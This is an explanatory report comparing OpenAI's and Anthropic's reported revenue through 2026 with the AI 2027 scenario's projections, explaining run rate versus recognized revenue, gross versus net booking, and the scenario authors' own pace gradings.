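# AI company revenue: what short-timeline scenarios predicted and what has been reported

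## What is being compared, and how is AI revenue counted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. People with "short timelines" think AGI will probably arrive within a few years, around 2027 to 2030, while people with "long timelines" think it is probably a decade or more away. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025), a study of the staff and money going into AI companies, lists some of the dates then in circulation: July 2027 in the scenario *AI 2027*, July 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and July 2047 as the even-odds date from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Part of the spread arises because these sources define AGI somewhat differently.

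Anyone can follow the revenue of the companies trying to build AGI, and there are two reasons to think that revenue bears on when AGI will arrive. The first is that revenue pays for computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue and the investment it attracts buy more computing power, and the computing power produces better AI. If AGI takes enormous amounts of computing power, somebody has to fund it, and investors won't wait indefinitely for a return.

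The other reason is that revenue shows how much customers value AI. A high test score may not carry over to useful work, but a firm that keeps paying for AI has some reason to believe it is getting something in return. In August 2026, by You and Bye's estimate, customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for models from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). This evidence is indirect, because revenue can rise when the technology improves or when an unchanged technology spreads to more users, which economists call diffusion, and total revenue alone doesn't show which has happened.

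Four kinds of prediction can be compared with the reported figures. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* tell a detailed story of how AGI might arrive, including a revenue path for a fictional leading company. Insiders, meaning people who have worked at the AI companies, have published forecasts. The companies give projections to investors. Outside researchers fit a growth rate to past revenue and extrapolate it. These predictions can differ greatly even for a single company. In 2025 OpenAI was projecting $100 billion or $125 billion of revenue for 2029, while the growth trend that Heninger and Kidd fitted to its past revenue led to $1.4 trillion for the same year.

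The predictions also use different measures of revenue. OpenAI's projections were for calendar years, while Epoch AI's trend lines use annualized figures taken at particular dates. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference is large for a company that triples in size every year.

### Run rate and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company books over a period under accounting rules (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP), and it is the figure in audited accounts. Run rate, also called annualized revenue, is revenue over a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. A company with $1 billion in revenue last month has a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of its revenue in the previous eleven months.

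Fast-growing companies like to quote run rates, partly because the number is bigger and partly because last year's revenue is out of date. But a private company can announce its run rate after a good month and keep quiet after a poor one, which is why Heninger and Kidd used annual revenue instead. A trend based on announced run rates may therefore be biased upwards.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of metered-use fees by 13, then adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and each contains exactly four weekends, so the calendar distorts the figure less than it would with months of unequal length. If metered customers paid $4 billion in the last 28 days and subscribers paid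 $0.5 billion in a month, the run rate would be $52 billion plus $6 billion, or $58 billion. Commentators often describe the method as the last 28 days times 13, as Evans (2026) did in a newsletter, but that covers only the metered part. The two-part method was public by the end of May 2026, when Willison (2026) quoted it from Reuters Breakingviews, which cited an unnamed person.

Anthropic warns that the number is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that it can swing with holiday usage. Anthropic also warns that it can include money from customers later found to be breaking its usage policies. The company estimated that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

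Less is known about OpenAI's method. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI takes what active subscriptions bring in over a month or a quarter and adds a projection of customers' usage for a whole year, based on recent data. This method is close to Anthropic's if the projection only scales up recent usage, but if it includes expected growth, OpenAI's run rate would be higher than what Anthropic would report for the same sales. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) supports the first reading, citing a report in The Information that the two companies annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways.

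### Converting one into the other

Under steady exponential growth there is an exact relation between the two measures. Call the run rate at the start of the year S and the run rate at the end E. If the rate grows by the same percentage every day, then after a fraction t of the year it stands at S × (E/S)^t. Adding up the revenue earned at each moment, from t = 0 to t = 1, gives

revenue for the year = (E − S) / ln(E/S)

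where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a company whose run rate rises from $18 billion on 1 January 2026 to $55 billion on 31 December, slightly more than a tripling. The difference is $37 billion, the ratio is 3.06, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.117, and so the company earns about $33 billion over the year.

So a company can have revenue of $33 billion in 2026 and a run rate of $55 billion at the end of that year. Someone who compared a predicted year-end run rate of $55 billion with actual 2026 revenue of $33 billion would wrongly conclude that a company exactly on schedule had fallen 40% short. In this example the run rate passes $33 billion in mid-July, so the mistake amounts to about five and a half months of growth. A calendar year's revenue is therefore best read as a run rate for the middle of the year, which is how Heninger and Kidd plot it.

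Real growth is not steady, which makes the formula less accurate. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, for which the formula gives revenue of $3.6 billion. The company recognized $4.585 billion, about a quarter more, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The main reason seems to be that growth came early. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts the run rate at $5 billion after seven months, when steady growth would have brought it to $3.6 billion. Applying the formula separately to those seven months and the remaining five gives $4.3 billion, and rounding in the announced run rates could plausibly account for most of the difference from the reported figure. The formula is good enough to keep readers from confusing run rate with recognized revenue, but an error of about 20% is quite possible when only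 the end points are known.

Anthropic's recognized revenue is also consistent with its run rates, which many people suspect are inflated. The company recognized $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion annualized. Its reported run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, about $71 billion at the end of September. The annualized revenue falls between the two, about where it should. The run rate was $81 billion by the end of October, which is higher than $67.8 billion mostly because it was measured later.

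### Gross and net booking

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20. An AI company that books the sale gross records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that books it net records $80 of revenue. Both are left with $80.

Anthropic books such sales gross, while OpenAI books certain partner sales net, including sales through Microsoft. The choice depends on who is the principal in the transaction and who is the agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios, says this is decided by who controls the relationship with the client and bears the final responsibility for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different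 conclusions, and that neither approach is necessarily wrong. Anthropic kept to gross booking in its October 2026 registration filing, as Collins (2026) notes in *Anthropic, First Read*.

A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. That is one unnamed person, but outsiders can check whether the figure is plausible. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three big cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). For the total to fall by 6% to 10%, the providers would have to keep roughly 15% to 25% of those sales, which is not an outlandish commission. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each provider, so outsiders cannot check the figure more closely.

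On these numbers, the dispute over booking matters fairly little when comparing revenue with a forecast, because a company that triples its revenue every year grows by 10% in about five weeks. The difference in booking matters more when comparing the two companies, but it accounted for only $4 billion to $6 billion of Anthropic's $25 billion run-rate lead over OpenAI in early September 2026.

### One company, two companies or the whole industry

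A prediction about "AI revenue" may refer to the leading company, the two largest combined, or every company selling AI. *AI 2027* gives revenue for OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever real company is ahead, so the fair comparison is with the leader at each date. Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the leader in 2026, and measured growth depends heavily on which measure is used. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled, from $13 billion to a little over $40 billion, while Anthropic's rose thirteenfold, from $5 billion to $65 billion. Their combined run rate grew nearly sixfold, and the leader's grew fivefold, from OpenAI's $13 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion.

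You and Bye prefer the combined figure because, they argue, some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with and passing a rival. The combined figure does not change when a customer moves from one company to the other. It is also flawed, though, because it adds gross sales to partly net sales.

Estimates for the whole industry are larger and less certain. In June 2026, the research firm Exponential View estimated generative AI revenue at around $175 billion a year, after removing double counting. If a programmer pays a software company for a coding tool, and the software company pays Anthropic for the model inside it, adding the two companies' revenues counts some of those dollars twice. Large technology companies are also hard to count. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has released no revenue data of its own since 2020, so a ranking of AI companies by revenue covers only those that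 report it.

### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A growth factor is the number by which revenue is multiplied in a year. A factor of 3 (written 3x) means revenue triples, an increase of 200%. The corresponding doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor). The last column below uses the conversion formula to give the year-end run rate as a multiple of the revenue earned that year.

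| Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) | Years to grow tenfold | Year-end run rate ÷ year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 | 5.7 | 1.22 |
| 2x | 12.0 | 3.3 | 1.39 |
| 3x | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.65 |
| 4x | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| 10x | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.56 |

Growth over part of a year can be misleading when converted to an annual rate. You and Bye report that the two companies' combined run rate rose 3.5x between the start of 2026 and August, which their chart converts to 7.5x a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the annual figure assumes that growth will continue at the same rate, and they note that it may already have been slowing. The shorter the period, the less meaningful the annual rate. Anthropic's rise from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October 2026 corresponds to nearly 5x a year, while its rise over the previous two months, from the $65 billion reported for the end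 of July, corresponds to 1.7x.

Charts of AI revenue usually have a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from $1 billion to $10 billion is the same as from $10 billion to $100 billion. Constant exponential growth appears as a straight line, a higher growth factor as a steeper line, and a slowdown as a bend. On an ordinary scale, the combined revenue of early 2024, $2.1 billion a year, would be plotted at a fiftieth of the height of the August 2026 figure, and readers could not see whether growth in the early years had been faster or slower than later. However, a logarithmic scale can make large sums look negligible. On a chart running from $1 billion to $1 trillion, a 10% cut in Anthropic's revenue, about $8 billion a year at the October rate, lowers the point by less than a sixtieth of the chart's height.

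## How much revenue have OpenAI and Anthropic reported since 2024?

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew from about $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $131 billion by the end of October 2026. That is a 62-fold increase, or a little over 4x a year, though growth was very uneven. Outsiders had only announcements and leaks to go on until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. They still have only those sources for OpenAI.

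### The run rates

Neither company publishes its run rate on a schedule. The table gives figures in billions of dollars. Figures marked "company" came from the company itself, and those marked "press" came from journalists or analysts, who often rely on unnamed sources or investor documents. Figures marked "derived" are sums or differences of other entries. None of the figures are audited.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
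|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.087 (press) | 2.0 (derived) | 2.1 (Epoch AI) |
| End of 2024 | 1 (company) | 5.5 (derived) | 6.5 (Epoch AI) |
| August 2025 | 5 (company) | 13 (press) | 18 (derived) |
| End of 2025 | 9 (company) | about 20 (company) | 30 (Epoch AI) |
| End of March to early April 2026 | 30 (company) | 25 (derived) | 55 (Epoch AI) |
| May 2026 | 47 (company) | none found | none found |
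| End of July to August 2026 | 65 (press) | over 40 (press) | 105 (Epoch AI) |
| End of September 2026 | 71 (company) | about 50 (press) | 121 (derived) |
| End of October 2026 | 81 (company) | about 50 (derived) | 131 (derived) |
| End of November 2026 | none found | about 50 (press) | none found |

The earliest Anthropic figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the combined figures marked "Epoch AI" come from You and Bye. The OpenAI entry for October assumes that the company's run rate stayed level between the September and November reports.

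The dates attached to these figures are approximate. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives Anthropic's run rate in July 2025 as $4 billion, while Epoch AI's data puts it at $5 billion by the end of that month. Both could be right, because Anthropic was growing so fast. You and Bye warn against taking growth rates between consecutive reports literally.

The table leaves out one press figure that was probably wrong. In late September 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, based on information given to investors. About two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported a figure close to $50 billion, citing documents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) describes the same gap.

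OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, an average run rate of $40 billion, which makes the lower figure of $50 billion much more believable than $70 billion. If growth was steady, reaching $70 billion by the end of the quarter would mean the run rate was about $20 billion at the start of July, less than OpenAI had in March. Reaching $50 billion would mean it started at $31 billion or $32 billion, which fits the other reports. So unless the $70 billion measured something other than recent sales, a widely repeated run rate was 40% too high, and several of OpenAI's other entries rely on the same kind of report.

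### Recognized revenue, profit and loss

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than the figures for OpenAI, which is still private and whose figures come from press reports of what it has told investors. US rules require the full-year accounts in a prospectus to be audited, although the quarterly accounts are normally unaudited. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, does not vouch for the accuracy of either, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

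The next table is also in billions of dollars. The adjusted operating result is revenue minus operating costs, excluding the cost of stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, certain charitable contributions.

| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic adjusted result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 0.38 | none found | about 3.7 | none found |
| 2025 | 4.585 | none found | about 13 | none found |
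| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | −0.6 | none found | none found |
| April to June 2026 | 11.555 | 2.2 | about 6.7 | −10.1 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.956 | 2.463 | about 10 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's 2024 figure is derived from the roughly twelvefold rise in 2025 revenue that Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The first-quarter figure for 2026 comes from documents for prospective investors that Fortune (2026) described in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, which matches the sum of the three quarterly figures.

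Two reports imply that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* put the increase over the second quarter at nearly 50%. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, put the second-quarter loss at $10.1 billion, or 150% of revenue. Third-quarter sales were nearly three times those of a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

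These figures also allow a rough estimate of revenue for all of 2026. If Anthropic's run rate had stopped growing on 31 October, the company would still recognize almost $20 billion in the fourth quarter and about $53 billion for the year. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December, it will recognize $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. With first-quarter revenue estimated at about $5.6 billion from its run rates, OpenAI's total for the year would be roughly $35 billion.

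Most of Anthropic's net loss in 2025 and the first half of 2026 came from non-cash accounting charges. In 2025 the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion and an operating loss of about $8 billion, but its net loss was about $42 billion. Most of the difference, roughly $34 billion, was an accounting charge on financing arrangements that could turn into Anthropic shares. When a company's value rises, the shares it may have to issue are worth more, and accounting rules can count that increase as a loss even though no money has left the company. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) also attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and identifies another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges.

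Anthropic's operating result, which is more informative about the business, improved from a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment, although part of that came from the timing of customers' payments and its own bills.

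In the third quarter, Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought on short contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

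OpenAI is in a much worse position, having lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter on the adjusted measure, down from $1.50 in the second. Adding $2.6 billion of stock-based pay brings the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion.

### Do the accounts bear out the run rates?

Anthropic's reported run rates are broadly consistent with its recognized revenue. Its run rate rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of the year. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures would imply 2024 revenue of $374 million, and the audited figure is about $380 million. The match is partly luck, since both run rates are rounded, but a seriously inflated run rate would have produced a larger gap. For 2025, recognized revenue was $4.585 billion, somewhat more than the run rates implied.

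Anthropic's recognized revenue was also close to what its run rates implied in the first two quarters of 2026. The run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion over the first quarter, which implies revenue of about $4.4 billion, and Anthropic recognized $4.73 billion. Second-quarter revenue was $46 billion annualized, an average centred on mid-May, and the run rate the company disclosed that month was $47 billion. Where the two measures differ, recognized revenue is usually a little higher than the run rates imply. If Anthropic had been announcing only its best months, one would expect recognized revenue to be lower.

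Some reports overstated Anthropic's revenue by confusing run rate with recognized revenue. Quartz (2026) compared the $47 billion run rate with "$10 billion in annual revenue" for the year before. That $10 billion is more than twice what Anthropic recognized in 2025. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the run rate from around the end of 2025 for the full year's revenue.

OpenAI's numbers are harder to test because both the run rates and the annual totals come from the press. Its run rates imply revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024 and $12 billion in 2025, close to the reported totals of about $3.7 billion and $13 billion. This suggests that the reported run rates are roughly right overall, but it doesn't rule out a single bad report like the one of $70 billion.

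### When growth sped up and when it slowed

Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, doubling about every seven and a half weeks. According to You and Bye, coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, may have passed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold.

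Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its run rate rose from $30 billion at the beginning of April to $65 billion at the end of July, doubling in about three and a half months. By the end of October it had reached $81 billion, a growth rate of 2.4x a year, at which doubling would take more than nine months. However, the July figure comes from a press report, and most of the increase after July came in October.

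Quarterly revenue shows the slowdown later and less sharply than the run rate does. Nolan reported that quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The third-quarter figure compares that quarter's average with the previous quarter's, so it includes growth that had already happened by June. Interpolating between the reports for May and July puts the run rate at about $55 billion at the end of June. It then rose by less than 30%, to $71 billion at the end of September.

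In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes some of the slowdown in growth to price cuts on new models and contract discounts, which took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. They explain only a small part of it, since revenue would otherwise have grown by 52% instead of 47%. A shortage of computing power may have mattered more. The company has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply, according to Franzen, and it expects the availability of computing power to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply, according to Ehsan.

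OpenAI grew slowly in the spring. Its second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion, an average run rate of $27 billion, which was only slightly above the $25 billion of late March. Over the summer, the run rate rose by more than half, from a little over $30 billion to about $50 billion. Demand for its newer models, including image models, increased what developers pay to build on them, and its business with companies doubled.

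OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and a fifth below the company's internal target, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal* and its unnamed sources. Because these figures are rounded, the run rate could have grown by several percent, but it did not grow at anything like the summer's pace, which would have added almost $20 billion in two months.

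The reported reasons don't explain the flat run rate very well. The *Journal*'s sources at least partly blame the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released it only in mid-November, after the run rate had been flat for six weeks. Forlini also mentions new competition from Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, which arrived even later, in late November and early December. According to Landymore, insiders say that customers have not increased their spending, which mostly restates the problem.

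Competition from Anthropic fits the dates better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and added $10 billion to its run rate in October. Customers may have sent their extra spending there, though nobody has published data that would show the same customers switching. If so, OpenAI stalled mainly because it lost market share, and the two companies' combined run rate is the better guide to demand. That combined figure still rose in October, from about $121 billion to $131 billion. Without a November figure for Anthropic, we can't yet tell whether that growth continued.

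Even if OpenAI's run rate stayed flat at $50 billion, its fourth-quarter revenue would be 25% higher than its third-quarter revenue, because the run rate was below $50 billion for most of the third quarter.

### How much of Anthropic's lead comes from gross booking?

At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion, about $31 billion more than OpenAI's. An unnamed source told Axios that booking revenue net would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. That would reduce its run rate to between $73 billion and $76 billion and its lead to between $23 billion and $26 billion, so gross booking would account for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the lead.

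The prospectus allows a rough check on that range. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.17 billion, about 19% of its revenue, on sales, marketing and partnerships. If that total includes the cloud providers' cut, as the word "partnerships" suggests, the cut must be less than 19% of revenue, because the total also covers Anthropic's own sales and marketing. Even subtracting the full 19% would leave Anthropic about $15 billion ahead.

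The choice of method also makes little difference to when Anthropic took the lead. In late March and early April, Anthropic's figure was $30 billion, or $27 billion to $28 billion with net booking, compared with about $25 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic was then growing by 10% in about a week, so with net booking it would have overtaken OpenAI only about a week later. By the second quarter, Anthropic was also well ahead in recognized revenue, with $11.6 billion against about $6.7 billion for OpenAI.

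### The whole industry

Exponential View's June 2026 estimate put the revenue run rate of all generative AI at around $175 billion, about twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Interpolation puts Anthropic at about $55 billion at the end of June and OpenAI at a little over $30 billion.

Very little of the other half comes from other companies that specialize in developing models. According to You and Bye, each of them had a run rate below $1 billion when last reported, in late 2025 or 2026. This group includes the Chinese laboratories, the French company Mistral, and xAI before SpaceX acquired it. The rest must therefore come mostly from large technology companies and from firms that sell products built on other companies' models. Estimates of this revenue are the least certain, because an analyst has to decide how much of a software subscription to count as AI.

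By late August, Exponential View estimated that the market was approaching $200 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had added almost $20 billion to their combined run rate since June, which would account for most of the market's growth over that period. They added roughly another $26 billion by the end of October, so the total has probably passed $200 billion unless the rest of the industry shrank.

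## What revenue did the AI 2027 scenario predict, and how has it fared?

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the story, AI systems take over programming early in 2027, then take over AI research, and finish the year far more capable than any human. The fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, so they included many dates and numbers that readers could check later. At the time of publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The revenue figures therefore belong to a scenario that is faster than their median forecast.

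### The revenue path

Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five authors, set out OpenBrain's finances in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The revenue figures for 2023 and 2024 are OpenAI's actual figures, rounded, and the rest are projections.

| Year | Revenue | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | |
| 2024 | $4 billion | 4.0x |
| 2025 | $14 billion | 3.5x |
| 2026 | $45 billion | 3.2x |
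| 2027 | $140 billion | 3.1x |

OpenAI's revenue had roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, and Dean assumed that growth would slow gradually from there. The slowdown was a judgement call, since two years of revenue give only one growth rate and can't show whether it is falling. Dean expected growth to hold up because some customers would pay high prices for AI agents, such as "drop-in remote workers" that a firm could use much like employees who work from home. The forecasting company FutureSearch separately worked out how OpenBrain might reach $100 billion by mid-2027.

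Dean warned that the financial projections depend heavily on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario, so the $140 billion for 2027 is an estimate of revenue if AI improves that quickly.

### Two targets for 2026 that don't match

The same supplement also puts the leading company's run rate at $50 billion by the end of 2026, and the authors later gave the scenario's figure as $55 billion. Neither figure fits with revenue of $45 billion over the year, because the table's growth factors imply a year-end run rate of about 1.7 times the year's revenue, or about $75 billion.

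The run rates show the same mismatch. The scenario put OpenBrain's run rate at $18 billion at the end of 2025. By the conversion formula, steady growth from there to $55 billion gives only about $33 billion in revenue for 2026. To earn $45 billion and still finish the year at a run rate of $55 billion, OpenBrain would have had to start at $36 billion, twice the scenario's figure, and grow by only half.

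AI 2027 probably treats a year's revenue and the run rate at the end of that year as roughly the same thing. The discrepancy amounts to three or four months of growth, which is enough to change the verdict in a close case, so the two targets are best tested separately.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $14 billion | about $13 billion (OpenAI) |
| Run rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
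| Revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | about $53 billion (Anthropic, assuming no growth after October) |
| Run rate at the end of 2026 | $50 billion to $55 billion | $81 billion at the end of October (Anthropic) |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue is far ahead of what AI 2027 predicted for OpenBrain. It passed $55 billion around the end of June 2026, half a year earlier than in the scenario. If OpenBrain had grown steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion, it would have reached about $46 billion by the end of October. Anthropic was then at $81 billion, about six months ahead at that growth rate. Booking revenue net would cut the lead to about five months.

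The lead is much smaller for annual revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about 7% below the scenario's figure. Anthropic's 2026 revenue should beat the scenario's $45 billion by nearly a fifth, a lead equal to less than two months of growth. If Anthropic's run rate only held at its October level, its revenue for the year passed $45 billion around 24 November.

OpenAI alone would be doing worse. Its revenue for 2026 will be roughly $35 billion, more than a fifth below Dean's figure. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, which only just matches the lower of the two year-end targets.

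### The first grading: about 65% of the predicted pace

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its own predictions in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If something takes three months in the scenario and six months in reality, the multiplier is 0.5.

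AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in October, after six months. Its valuation therefore grew at between a third and a half of the predicted pace. The scenario's authors calculated 44%.

By the same method, revenue is slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 predicted a run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. At the scenario's growth rate, the extra $2 billion would take about a month to add. Revenue therefore grew in nine months by about as much as the scenario predicted for ten, which gives a multiplier of about 1.1.

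To combine the 15 numbers, the graders grouped the predictions into categories and took the mean or median across the categories. This gave results between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. They are more uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and wanted the grade to reflect that. Their choice of weights is reasonable, but the 65% depends a good deal on it.

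Test scores were one reason for the low grade. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 72% at the start. The best actual score was 74.5%. A second measure, from the evaluation group METR, estimates the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the authors' forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace of the path they had originally published, which contained an error.

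AI 2027's authors thought most of its non-numerical predictions were on pace. One exception was the race between companies, where they estimated that the leader was at most two months ahead.

At 65% of the scenario's speed, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### The second grading: 70% to 90%

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (16 August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

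Part of the rise from 65% may be due to changes in what the authors graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also began grading the speedup from AI inside the companies separately from the speedup available to the public. The biggest miss in August was public attention to AI, which has little to do with how fast AI improves.

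Among the non-numerical predictions, the authors considered the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 section did worse. It predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a high priority, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

The leading company's revenue run rate was about one month ahead of the AI 2027 scenario at the end of 2025, two and a half months ahead by the end of March 2026 and six months ahead by the end of June. Anthropic built almost all of that lead in the first half of 2026. Its revenue has since grown at roughly the scenario's rate, so the lead has stayed at about six months.

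### Why did revenue run ahead of the coding speedup?

One of the lowest grades in February, a multiplier of only 17%, was for "uplift", the speedup that AI gives to software research at the AI companies. Most of the shortfall comes from a mistake about the starting point, so the grade is weaker evidence than it appears against a scenario in which AI accelerates its own development.

AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. METR then ran a randomized trial in which open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for April. On the pace multiplier, that counts as almost no progress in nine months, even though the project believes the speedup grew considerably over that time. The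 project acknowledged in a comment that the grade is arguably too harsh for this reason, and the speedup being graded can't be observed directly.

Revenue can also grow quickly without any speedup in AI research. A customer will pay for a coding agent as soon as it saves more money than it costs. But faster programming only partly speeds up AI research, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need scarce computing power. The median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was a 2x speedup in coding, which the AI Futures Project took to mean a speedup of much less than 2x for software research as a whole.

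The run rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from over $500 million in September 2025 to over $2.5 billion in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They also reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

The AI-driven speedup in AI progress may since have moved about as far ahead of the scenario as revenue is on the run-rate measure. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cited a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that this would put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario.

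But that estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and the 80% is a guess. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing faster largely because it can run more experiments, AI accounts for less of the acceleration, and the five-month lead shrinks or disappears. At the end of 2025, it was fair to say that revenue was ahead of the scenario and the AI speedup was behind it. As of December 2026, it is no longer clear that the speedup is behind.

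### Valuation has nearly caught up

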